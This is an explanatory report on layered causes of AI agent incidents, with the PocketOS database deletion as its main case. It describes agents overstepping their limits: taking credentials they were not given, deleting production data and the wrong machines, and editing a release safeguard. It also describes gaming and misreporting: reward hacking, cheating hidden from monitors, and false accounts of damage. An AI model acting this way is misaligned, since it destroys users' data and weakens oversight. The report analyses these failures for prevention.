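# Multi-layer failures in deployed AI agent systems

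## What is a multi-layer failure, and what are the layers?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. People use agents to write and run code, answer customers, manage cloud servers and pay bills. When an agent causes harm, its own mistake is often only one cause. Someone may have given it more access than the task needed, a check may have been missing or switched off, or the people in charge may have had reasons to accept the risk. For example, when an agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS, the deletion command was one of several causes.

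A multi-layer failure is an incident in which existing weaknesses in other layers allow an agent's error to cause harm. The layers are the design of the agent, the safeguards around it, and the decisions and incentives of the people who build, host and run it. Safety researchers developed the idea before it was applied to AI, by studying nuclear and chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals, and they still disagree about how best to state it.

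### The parts of an agent and the parties behind them

Suppose a building firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model at the agent's centre is a trained network that takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The scaffold is the software around the model that assembles its instructions, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) includes faults in the scaffold among the causes of incidents. For instance, an agent may fail to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages.

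Tools are the functions that the agent can call. The building firm's agent has three, which open the invoice mailbox, search the supplier list and send payment orders to the bank. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens by which the bank recognises the agent and decides what to allow. Tools and credentials can differ in scope. For example, the payment tool may offer only a "pay invoice" function, while the key it uses would authorise any transfer from the account. Memory is whatever the scaffold stores from earlier runs and gives back to the model, such as a note that a supplier has changed its name.

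Several parties supply or control these parts. A model developer trains the model. An agent product maker, sometimes the same company, writes the scaffold and chooses the default settings. A platform, here the bank, is a service on which the agent acts, and it determines what each credential permits. The operator, here the building firm, starts the agent, gives it access and can stop it. A third party is someone the agent harms who neither built nor ran it, such as an unpaid supplier. Usually none of them sees the whole arrangement. The model developer does not know which credentials the firm has given the agent, and the bank may not know that its customer's orders come from software.

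### Incidents and hazards

The usual definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which published them in 2024. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm must fall under one of four heads:

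- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so a wrong payment that costs the firm money is an incident. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses are hazards, so if the bank had blocked the wrong payment, the episode would have been a hazard. Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design and operating context as possible hazards, so an unlimited payment key can be a hazard from the day the firm issues it.

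### Reason's account: active failures and latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, gave the best-known account of how such causes combine. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts looking for the person who blundered with assuming that people err and looking for why the defences failed. Hazardous technologies have many layers of defence, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, people who monitor the process, and procedures. Reason compared these layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment.

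The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and breaches of procedure, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions result from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing, lead people to make errors, while others, such as an unreliable alarm, leave lasting gaps in the defences. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed, because swatting mosquitoes one at a time doesn't stop more from coming.

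Reason's slices are all defences, but the layers of a multi-layer failure also include the agent's design and the incentives behind the decisions. Reason also wrote about people, so with an agent, a wrong tool call takes the place of a surgeon's or pilot's slip. Ezell and colleagues order the causes in much the same way, placing an agent's "cognitive errors", such as misunderstanding a request, closest to the incident and tracing them back to the agent's development and the conditions of its use.

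Now let the building firm's agent go wrong. One Friday in April an invoice for £48,000 arrives from Alder Timber. The supplier list also holds Alder Timbers North, an unrelated company close to insolvency. The agent selects the wrong record and pays it. That is the active failure. The latent conditions are these:

- In January the firm gave the agent a bank key with no upper limit, though almost all its invoices are below £5,000.
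- In March the finance manager switched off the step in which a person approves each payment, because it interrupted her fifty times a week.
- The bank compares the payee's name with the account and returned a "close match" warning, but the scaffold passes on only errors and discards warnings.
- The firm checks its accounts against its bank statements once a month. By the time anyone notices, Alder Timbers North has spent most of the money.

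Suppose the agent selects the wrong payee once in 200 payments, and that the approval step and the name check, when working, each miss one wrong payment in ten. If they miss independently of each other, a wrong payment gets through once in 200 × 10 × 10 = 20,000 payments. At fifty payments a week, that is once in nearly eight years. If neither safeguard is working, one gets through every four weeks, even though the agent's own error rate hasn't changed.

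### Spreading faults and groups of agents

A single fault that spreads through a system can look like a multi-layer failure from outside, because both cause damage in many places. For example, a scaffold might read the comma in a €1,200 invoice as a decimal point and record the amount as €1.20. The wrong figure then passes into the ledger, the tax return and the cash forecast. All the later errors follow from the first, so correcting it would have prevented them.

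In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2023) explains the difference using two meanings of "cause". In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last, whereas in Reason's model each failed barrier is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. For example, the finance manager's decision in March did not make the agent choose the wrong supplier or make the scaffold discard the bank's warning. The distinction is not perfectly sharp because, as Hopkins concedes, barriers sometimes depend on one another so closely that the collapse of one brings down the rest.

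A failure is multi-agent if several agents took part, and multi-layer if the harm required several kinds of weakness. The OECD definitions cover harm from interactions between AI systems, including agents. A purchasing agent might order more timber whenever the supplier's agent offers a discount, while the supplier's agent offers a discount whenever orders rise, until the buyer's yard is full. An incident can be both multi-agent and multi-layer, but neither implies the other. The wrong payment involved one agent and at least three layers, and a hundred agents that share one faulty model can all fail at once for that single reason.

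### Leveson's account: inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks that the search for failed parts and barriers misses a growing class of accidents. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox, the computer did this. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, so it stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

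Every component worked as specified, including the sensor, the computer and the relief valve. Leveson calls this a system accident, a term she takes from Charles Perrow, and distinguishes it from accidents caused by component failures, including cascading ones. More reliable parts would not have helped, because the plant lacked a constraint requiring water to be flowing whenever catalyst entered.

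Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management board, issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its internal picture of the state of the process. Accidents happen when nobody has set the right constraint, when commands are wrong or badly carried out, when feedback is missing or late, or when the process model no longer matches reality. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) presents this as an extension of the older view, since component failures still cause losses and engineers still have to control them.

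In the case of the wrong payment, the missing constraint is that money may leave the account only if the invoice and the order name the same company as payee. The name check came closest to enforcing this, but the scaffold discarded its warning, as its makers had designed it to do.

Researchers disagree about how different the two accounts are. Leveson has called the Swiss cheese model a new version of the domino theory of the 1930s. Hopkins replies that Reason never assumed one failed barrier makes the next one fail, and finds Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) also defends Reason's model as systemic, because it covers senior decision-makers as well as front-line staff. The defenders have the stronger argument about the domino comparison, but the reactor is still a difficult case for anyone working from a list of barriers. Reason's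 definition allows the missing rule to be called a latent condition in the design, yet the list would not have led anyone to it, because nobody had ever put a barrier there.

### What each account leads an investigator to look for

According to *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, the choice of accident model affects what an investigation finds, because the model's assumptions shape how investigators analyze the accident.

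An investigator who follows Reason starts with the harm and lists every safeguard that stood, or should have stood, between the agent's action and that harm. For each safeguard, the investigator asks why it did not prevent the harm, who made the decision that left the gap, and when. For the building firm, this produces the list above, in which two of the four entries have dates.

An investigator following Leveson starts with the constraint and maps everyone who had a part in enforcing it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of course notes on Leveson's method, has the investigator record each party's safety responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and the mistaken beliefs behind those actions. The worked example is Comair flight 5191, which in 2006 took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, one too short for the aircraft. Nothing on the aircraft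 had failed. The airport authority relied on official notices to tell pilots where the airport no longer matched their charts. The airline relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to carry the local notices, but the controller had left some of them out.

The same exercise for the wrong payment gives this:

| Party | Responsibility | Unsafe action | Context | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
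| Finance manager (operator) | Approve payments | Switched off the approval step | Fifty requests a week, nearly all correct | The bank will stop a payment to the wrong company |
| Agent product maker | Show the operator what matters | Built a scaffold that discards warnings | Warnings had cluttered the model's input in testing | A person approves every payment |
| Bank (platform) | Check the payee's name | Sent a warning and paid anyway | Customers complain about blocked payments | Someone at the customer's end reads the warnings |

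Each party relied on a check that another party had already given up. A list of failed barriers would include all three gaps, but it would make it harder to see that each party thought its own gap was harmless because it was relying on the other two.

### The hindsight objection

A sceptic can reply that any accident can be explained this way, because an investigator who knows the outcome can always find a setting, a budget or a meeting that might have been different. Reason had the same worry. Larouzee and Le Coze quote his 1997 remark that the pendulum "may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the event, and his later admission that no crucial experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model. They also cite a warning by Young and colleagues that investigations can become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause was ordinary human error.

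Leveson's method has the same difficulty, because it considers a wider range of causes. Her discussion of an airliner that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how much freedom an investigator has. The pilot meant to enter a radio beacon called Rozo but typed "R", which selected a different beacon. Leveson lists seven explanations of that step, from pilot error to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each fully accounts for it. She concludes that an investigator should record all seven, but a sceptic will ask what rule would exclude an eighth.

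Reason held that people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee. Hopkins grants that an accident has infinitely many causes without which it would not have happened (an injured worker could have stayed at home that day), and recommends considering only those that someone could have controlled. Together, these points suggest that an account of a multi-layer failure must name conditions that existed before the incident and whose removal would have prevented or reduced the harm.

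At the building firm, the approval step passes the test for a layer. The settings log shows that the step was off from March, and a person comparing the invoice with the order would probably have caught the mistake. A limit on the key would have blocked the payment. Weekly checks of the accounts would not have stopped it but would have saved part of the money. The claim that the firm had a careless attitude to AI fails the test unless someone can say what the firm would otherwise have done and how that would have changed the result.

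The discarded warning is a harder case because the approval step was off, so nobody would have read the warning even if the scaffold had passed it on. Sometimes the outcome would have changed only if two conditions had been removed together, and the test has to allow for such pairs. It also has to allow for a negative result. If correcting every named condition would not have reduced the harm, the multi-layer account of that incident is wrong, even though Reason's general model cannot be refuted.

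Under this test, the trigger matters little. Leveson argues that the pesticide plant at Bhopal, which leaked poison gas in 1984, was in such a state that something else would have set off a disaster if a worker had not left out one safety disk. Likewise, correcting the entry for Alder Timber would have protected the firm only until another pair of similar names came up.

A condition that passes the test doesn't have to be anyone's fault, either. Reason wrote that the decisions behind latent conditions may be mistaken but need not be, and the MIT notes advise investigators to ask why an action made sense to the person at the time. Someone interrupted fifty times a week, for example, has a real reason to want fewer interruptions.

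Sometimes there is good evidence that people could have known of a condition beforehand. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, after the catalyst reacted with a liquid that everyone there thought was harmless to it. Earlier tests had shown that the two did not react. According to Leveson, the composition of the catalyst had changed since then, nobody had repeated the tests, and similar incidents had already happened at other Shell sites without causing an explosion.

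## How did one agent's action delete a company's database and its backups?

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. A production database holds the live data that customers depend on. The same command removed the backups that PocketOS kept with its cloud host, Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

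PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event in a long post the next day, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the host, published the company's detailed account a few days later. They agree about the command that did the damage but not about the access token or the backups. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented by the time the data was recovered.

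### The deletion, step by step

Jer Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a key or password was not the one a service expected. Crane does not say what the task was or which credential failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of cloud storage that works like a virtual hard disk, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

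The agent needed an access token to do this, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach its services. The agent then used curl, a command-line program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single request. The request contained the token, the instruction volumeDelete and the volume's identification number, but did not mention staging or production. The token was valid, so Railway's system deleted the volume at once. Crane says this took nine seconds.

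The volume held the production database. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how an agent working in staging came to use the number of a production volume.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. The newest backup that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the firms newest to PocketOS had no account in the restored database, although the payment processor was still billing them.

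The outage is usually reported as 30 hours, as in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Crane's post, however, 30 hours is the time since the deletion, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then, so the complete outage may have been shorter. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, classes the event as an incident rather than a hazard.

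Abdelwahab independently confirms the end of this sequence: the text of the command, the production volume, and a token that the agent found on a user's machine. Railway would have seen the request but not the Cursor session behind it. Crane is the only source for the rest, including the staging task, the credential mismatch, the unrelated file, the purpose of the token, the agent's instructions, and the nine seconds.

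### Anthropic's model and Cursor's guardrails

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had seen it take credentials without asking. According to the model's system card, a February 2026 report on its testing, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but the model was not logged in. It searched for an access token, found one that it knew belonged to another user, and used it. In another case, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and used the command-line tool curl to post in a public channel from the user's account.

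These cases closely resemble the first half of the PocketOS sequence, in which the agent lacked a credential, searched for one, and used a token meant for something else. They show that Anthropic knew of this weakness, though the card gives no rate for it. The deletion itself was harder to foresee. In more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, some involving the deletion of data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more careful about destructive actions than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. In tests where it operated a graphical interface, however, it worked around obstacles without permission more often than earlier models, even when its instructions discouraged this.

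Other developers' models behave similarly. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents restricted database accounts and planted an administrator's credential in one of the tables. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These models were much smaller than Opus 4.6, so the rates don't carry over, but the experiment suggests that much of the risk comes from leaving a credential where an agent can find it.

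Cursor's part is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands that would alter or destroy production environments. The Daily WTF, a website about programming failures, reads the promise more narrowly, to mean that Cursor blocks unsafe operations in its own tools. For outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to other software, it says Cursor asks a person to approve each action unless the user has put the tool on a list of exceptions. The article assumes that PocketOS had switched this protection off.

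It offers no evidence of PocketOS's settings, however. The rule about outside tools would not have covered this deletion, because the agent sent its request with an ordinary command, not through Railway's MCP tools. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. If it didn't, the weakness lay in Cursor's product or its settings. If it did and someone agreed, the approval step failed for a different reason.

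Crane also argues that the agent broke explicit rules, both Cursor's own and those that PocketOS had written for the project. His post quotes only one rule about destructive actions, which forbids irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume clearly violates the spirit of that rule but not its wording.

Nothing outside the model would have enforced even a perfectly worded rule. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, score AI incidents by whether an insurer could reconstruct and cover the loss. They gave PocketOS zero out of three for its control boundary, because a ban that exists only as an instruction does not stop an agent that holds a working key. Crane likewise wrote that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

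### Railway's tokens, deletions and backups

Crane's main complaint about Railway is that "every token is effectively root", meaning that any token gives full access. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that Railway offers several levels of access. An account token covers everything the user has, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. Users can also grant specific permissions to outside apps through OAuth. PocketOS's token was an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

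The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a project token and found no step for choosing permissions, because a token's scope depends on where in Railway's interface the user creates it. Even the narrowest token allows any action within its environment. Crane was therefore wrong that tokens cannot be limited by environment, but right that a developer could not create one that only managed domains.

This weakens Abdelwahab's statement that "the right scope existed". Customers' web addresses normally lead to production, so a token for managing them would normally need access to the production environment, which would also have let it delete the production volume.

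The second weakness was that Railway's 48-hour undo period applied only to deletions made through its web dashboard. A user who deleted a volume there could change their mind before Railway erased it. When a script or agent deleted a volume through the API, the interface for software, Railway erased it immediately. Crane points out that Railway had promoted its MCP server to users of coding agents the day before the incident. Abdelwahab presents that server as the safer route because it offers a fixed set of tools and leaves no long-lived tokens on disk, but agents didn't have to use it.

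Railway's documentation warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and Crane concluded from this that Railway stored the backups in the volume itself. The Daily WTF doubts that this was literally true. According to Abdelwahab, the API performed a cascading delete, which removes a record along with any records attached to it, and this made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. Under either explanation, one command had removed the original data and every recent copy Crane could reach that day.

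### The case against PocketOS

Many readers of Crane's post thought he was blaming his suppliers for his own choices. When some said he had given the agent too much access, he answered "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. That fairly describes what he intended, but an agent can use any key it can read, and PocketOS had left a long-lived token in a file on a machine where the agent could run commands.

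The Daily WTF makes the fullest case against PocketOS. It argues that even a token limited to domains should not have been stored in the company's code, that PocketOS should have read the documentation for something as important as backups, and that it should not have relied on one company for both its live data and its recent backups. The writer infers from the three-month-old backup that PocketOS had once kept copies elsewhere and then stopped. This is plausible, but Crane has not confirmed it. It is also unclear whether the token was in the company's shared code, since Abdelwahab says only that it was on a user's machine.

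Crane argues that he was using the most capable model on sale, with written safety rules, in a popular tool, as the vendors recommend. His case is strongest on the token, because few people would expect a key made for web addresses to be able to erase a database, and Railway gave no warning that it could. His case is weakest on the backups, because Railway had documented the danger and PocketOS could have kept a recent copy elsewhere on its own.

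### Recovery and Railway's changes

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the customer got all of it back, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes an email from Railway confirming the restoration. So the three months of bookings Crane had described as gone were missing for about two days. The lasting harm was the disruption to the rental firms and the work of repairing their records.

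According to Kaya and colleagues, Railway restored the data from its own backups. They compare the case with two others. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a user's production database, which was restored with the platform's rollback function. In February 2026, another agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club and its automatic snapshots, and Amazon's support staff found an internal copy. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived in a layer that the agent could not reach.

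Railway changed its API within a week. In *Changelog #0288* of 1 May, it announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted through the dashboard already did. It also delayed the deletion of the backups and promised to review how users create tokens. In September 2026, Railway added commands for scheduling backups and for restoring a database to its state at a chosen moment (*Changelog #0306*). The restored copy goes into a separate service, so the original is unchanged. The same release lets users connect agents to Railway's MCP server with their existing command-line login.

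### Which single change would have prevented the deletion?

Most of Railway's completed changes make a deletion reversible but do not stop an agent from carrying one out. The table shows these two effects separately for the main changes available before 24 April.

| Change | Who could have made it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports the mismatch and waits | Anthropic, Cursor | Prevents the deletion |
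| The token is somewhere the agent cannot read | PocketOS | Prevents it, unless another usable key is within reach |
| The token works only for domains | Railway | Prevents it |
| The token works only in production | PocketOS | Probably changes nothing |
| A person approves each command | Cursor, PocketOS | Prevents it if the person reads the command |
| Railway asks the owner to confirm by email | Railway | Prevents it if the agent cannot read the email |
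| API deletions are reversible for 48 hours | Railway | Makes the data quickly recoverable |
| A recent backup sits with another company | PocketOS | Makes most of the data recoverable |

The first change would have been enough to prevent the deletion, but no one could enforce it with a setting. Anthropic can train a model to ask more often, and Cursor and PocketOS can instruct it to, but the instructions already in place did not work. The other changes are settings or features that work regardless of what the model does.

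Confirmation is the most disputed of them. An agent can type a volume's name into a confirmation box as easily as a person can, so Crane wants a check that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message or an email. The Daily WTF replies that most cloud providers ask for no confirmation in their APIs, since anyone who presents a valid key presumably meant to act. Automated scripts also delete storage routinely, and messaging a person each time would delay them. The reply is reasonable for scripts that someone wrote and tested, but an agent composes its commands as it goes, so a valid key is much weaker evidence that any person wanted the result.

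The undo period would have removed most of the harm, although the deletion would still have happened. Crane noticed within ten minutes, and with 48 hours to reverse the command, he could probably have had the database running again the same afternoon. Restoring an outside backup would have taken longer and lost any changes made since the last copy. The undo period also protects against more kinds of mistakes than moving the token would. If PocketOS had hidden this token, another key in another file could have led to the same result, but a delayed deletion can be reversed whichever key was used, and even if a person made the mistake. Someone still has to notice in time, which is less certain for a volume that nobody uses every day.

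Several of these changes would each have prevented the loss on their own, and different companies could have made them. Crane can truthfully say that a narrower token would have saved his database, and his critics can say the same of storing the token properly. These facts don't determine how much blame each company deserves without some further rule for dividing it.

### What the agent's "confession" is worth

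Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, had not read Railway's documentation, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane called this a written confession and presented it as "the agent on the record".

The agent's answer to Crane's question is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model writes its answer from the text in its input, which here would have included the rules, Crane's question, and probably the earlier commands. The Daily WTF points out that the model could list the rules because they were in that text. The list doesn't show how the rules affected the agent when it sent the command. Crane's question also invited an apology, and Live Science notes that AI agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what the user seems to want.

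Asked the same question by an upset founder, the agent would probably have given much the same apology whether a project file had wrongly labelled the production volume as disposable staging storage or the agent had confused two identification numbers. The apology is therefore little help in choosing between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

Agents' reports can also be wrong about plain facts. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent in the Replit case called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin then recovered the data. Anthropic lists misrepresented tool results among the most common problems it saw while training Opus 4.6, though it cautions that behaviour during training does not directly reflect the final model. In the experiment by Kaya and colleagues, at least 4% of the reports that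 agents wrote after causing damage missed or denied the damage.

The Daily WTF goes further and treats the agent's reply as no explanation at all. That is right about the agent's motives, but the reply is still useful for finding out what happened, because some of its statements can be checked. For example, the log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation.

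The log would be much better evidence. Leung and colleagues recommend keeping an unalterable record of each run, including the model version, the settings, the instructions and other text the model received, its tool calls and their results. In the PocketOS case, investigators could use such a record to see what the agent had read just before it sent the command, where it got the volume's number, and whether anyone approved the request. Crane's post includes the command and the apology, but not the log.

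## How does the design of an agent contribute to incidents?

The PocketOS deletion began with a credential mismatch, a common problem in software. A conventional script would have stopped with an error message, but the agent looked for another way to finish and found a key that could delete a volume. Whether such an obstacle causes a delay or data loss depends partly on how developers train the model and partly on the scaffold and tools around it.

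### Ordinary faults in agent software

Many of the obstacles come from bugs in the software around the model. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, collected resolved problem reports and accepted code changes from 40 popular Python projects on GitHub, most of them used for building agents. They used GPT-4.1 to remove those that did not concern bugs, which left 13,602, and then drew a random sample of 385 that kept the proportions of four kinds of project. Two of the researchers described each fault in the sample and grouped the descriptions into 34 types under four broad headings.

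| Group | Faults | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | Clashing software versions, errors that the program hides |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | Wrong model settings, agents that fail to stop |
| Context and memory | 67 | Misread data formats, wrong timestamps in stored records |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | Rejected tool calls, missing credentials, wrong file paths |

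The published counts add up to 370, not 385. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data the next one required. Changes in outside software libraries came second, at 22%. Only 24 of the faults made the agent behave strangely. Far more produced an error or a crash, so the faults create obstacles for the agent but seldom cause the harm directly.

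A fault is more dangerous when it hides an error, because an agent that receives no error carries on as if the last step had worked. In the database project MindsDB, for example, errors from a delete operation never reached the user. The building firm's agent scaffold had the same weakness when it discarded the bank's warning.

Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, and 122 of them said the classification broadly matched their experience. Some said it lacked categories for breakdowns between cooperating agents and for approval requests that never reach a person.

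The counts measure what developers report and fix, not what causes harm. A library version conflict may stop an agent from starting, so someone reports it quickly and nobody is harmed, whereas an access key with too many permissions causes no error until an agent misuses it. The researchers also excluded reports of users' mistakes, such as a badly configured environment, and only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications. The large share of infrastructure faults is therefore weak evidence of their share of incidents.

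### Persistence and the wrong virtual machines

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how a persistent agent responded to an obstacle of this kind. A user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, to delete three remote virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. The agent could not find their names where it looked. Without asking, it chose three other machines, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost.

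In a second case, a job could not read its files in cloud storage. The agent searched hidden folders for stored credentials, copied an access token to another machine and restarted the job. The user had asked it to keep the job running but had not authorised it to move credentials.

OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively, so that the model assumes anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Under that assumption, an order to delete machines 1, 2 and 3 does not rule out deleting machine 5. No user can list everything an agent should leave alone. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is part of the cause, and it observed that the effects can be stronger when the system prompt urges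 the model to keep going.

After the release, users reported that the model had deleted their files and production data. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes these reports as an incident. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one user, Matt Shumer, had turned on full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the user's computer. The public reports are weaker evidence about causes than the virtual machine case, where OpenAI could compare the user's request with the agent's actions.

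OpenAI had also changed how it discouraged the model from overwriting users' work. Earlier models came with extra instructions against it, but for GPT-5.6 OpenAI relied on training instead, so that the model could work more independently. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at leaving other people's changes alone, and equally good at finishing a task without overwriting them. The test does not cover choosing the wrong machine, so it cannot show whether the missing instructions contributed to that deletion.

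An agent is more useful if it persists when it hits a bug, such as a wrong file path. But a refused permission also reaches the model as an error message, and the model should respect it instead of working around it.

### How training rewards shortcuts

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

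Suppose the maker of the building firm's payment agent trains it on practice invoices and gives it one point for each invoice it settles by the end of the day. Some invoices don't match the order. The agent can then either write to the supplier or edit the order to match the invoice. Writing to the supplier settles half of these invoices in time, while editing the order settles all of them. At first the agent edits the order in 5% of these cases.

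Suppose also that each round of training scales the use of each method in proportion to its average score. Editing scores 1 and writing scores 0.5, so the odds of editing double every round:

odds of editing after *n* rounds = (5 / 95) × 2ⁿ

After five rounds the agent edits the order in 63% of cases, and after ten rounds in 98%. The score depended only on whether the agent settled the invoice, so it rewarded falsified orders even though nobody intended that. Real training methods are more complicated, but they create the same tendency.

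Checking the work helps if it catches enough shortcuts. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the edited orders and give those orders no points, editing scores 1 − *c* on average. Editing becomes rarer only when this is below 0.5, the average score for writing to suppliers, so reviewers must catch more than half of the edited orders. If writing to suppliers worked only one time in ten, they would have to catch more than 90%. Hard tasks therefore need better checking than easy ones, and on an impossible task every shortcut that reviewers miss earns more than honest work.

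Penalties can also teach a model to hide cheating rather than stop it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in the reasoning.

GPT-5.6 Sol took shortcuts so often that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, could not give it a single score. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, the result was 11.3 hours if METR counted the shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. OpenAI has not shown that rewarding shortcuts led to the deletion of the virtual machines. The connection is plausible because an agent scored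 only on whether it finishes the job has no reason to prefer a permitted method.

### Tools, editable rules and the option to stop

The payment agent can falsify an order only because someone gave it a tool that edits orders. If it could read orders but not change them, it could not take this shortcut, however strongly its training had reinforced it. This restriction follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires.

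Agents can themselves break this principle when they set up other agents. OpenAI's (2026) system card for its later model GPT-6 Astra describes a test that replayed employees' past coding sessions, using the new model and simulated tools. One user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks and merge the results. The model switched on every available action in the helper's connections to chat, code and task systems, and switched off approval for individual actions.

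Another weakness is letting an agent edit the rules that restrain it, because those rules then offer little protection. In a second replayed session, a user asked to release emergency changes from an unreviewed branch, a separate copy of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main branch. GPT-6 Astra edited the release script to permit an exception and then attempted the release, although the user had not asked it to change the rule. The same problem can affect an agent's standing instructions. The agent MJ Rathbun, for example, could edit the file describing its own personality.

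An agent also needs a practical way to stop and ask. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, which is a written list of actions that need the user's approval. In workplace tests that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%.

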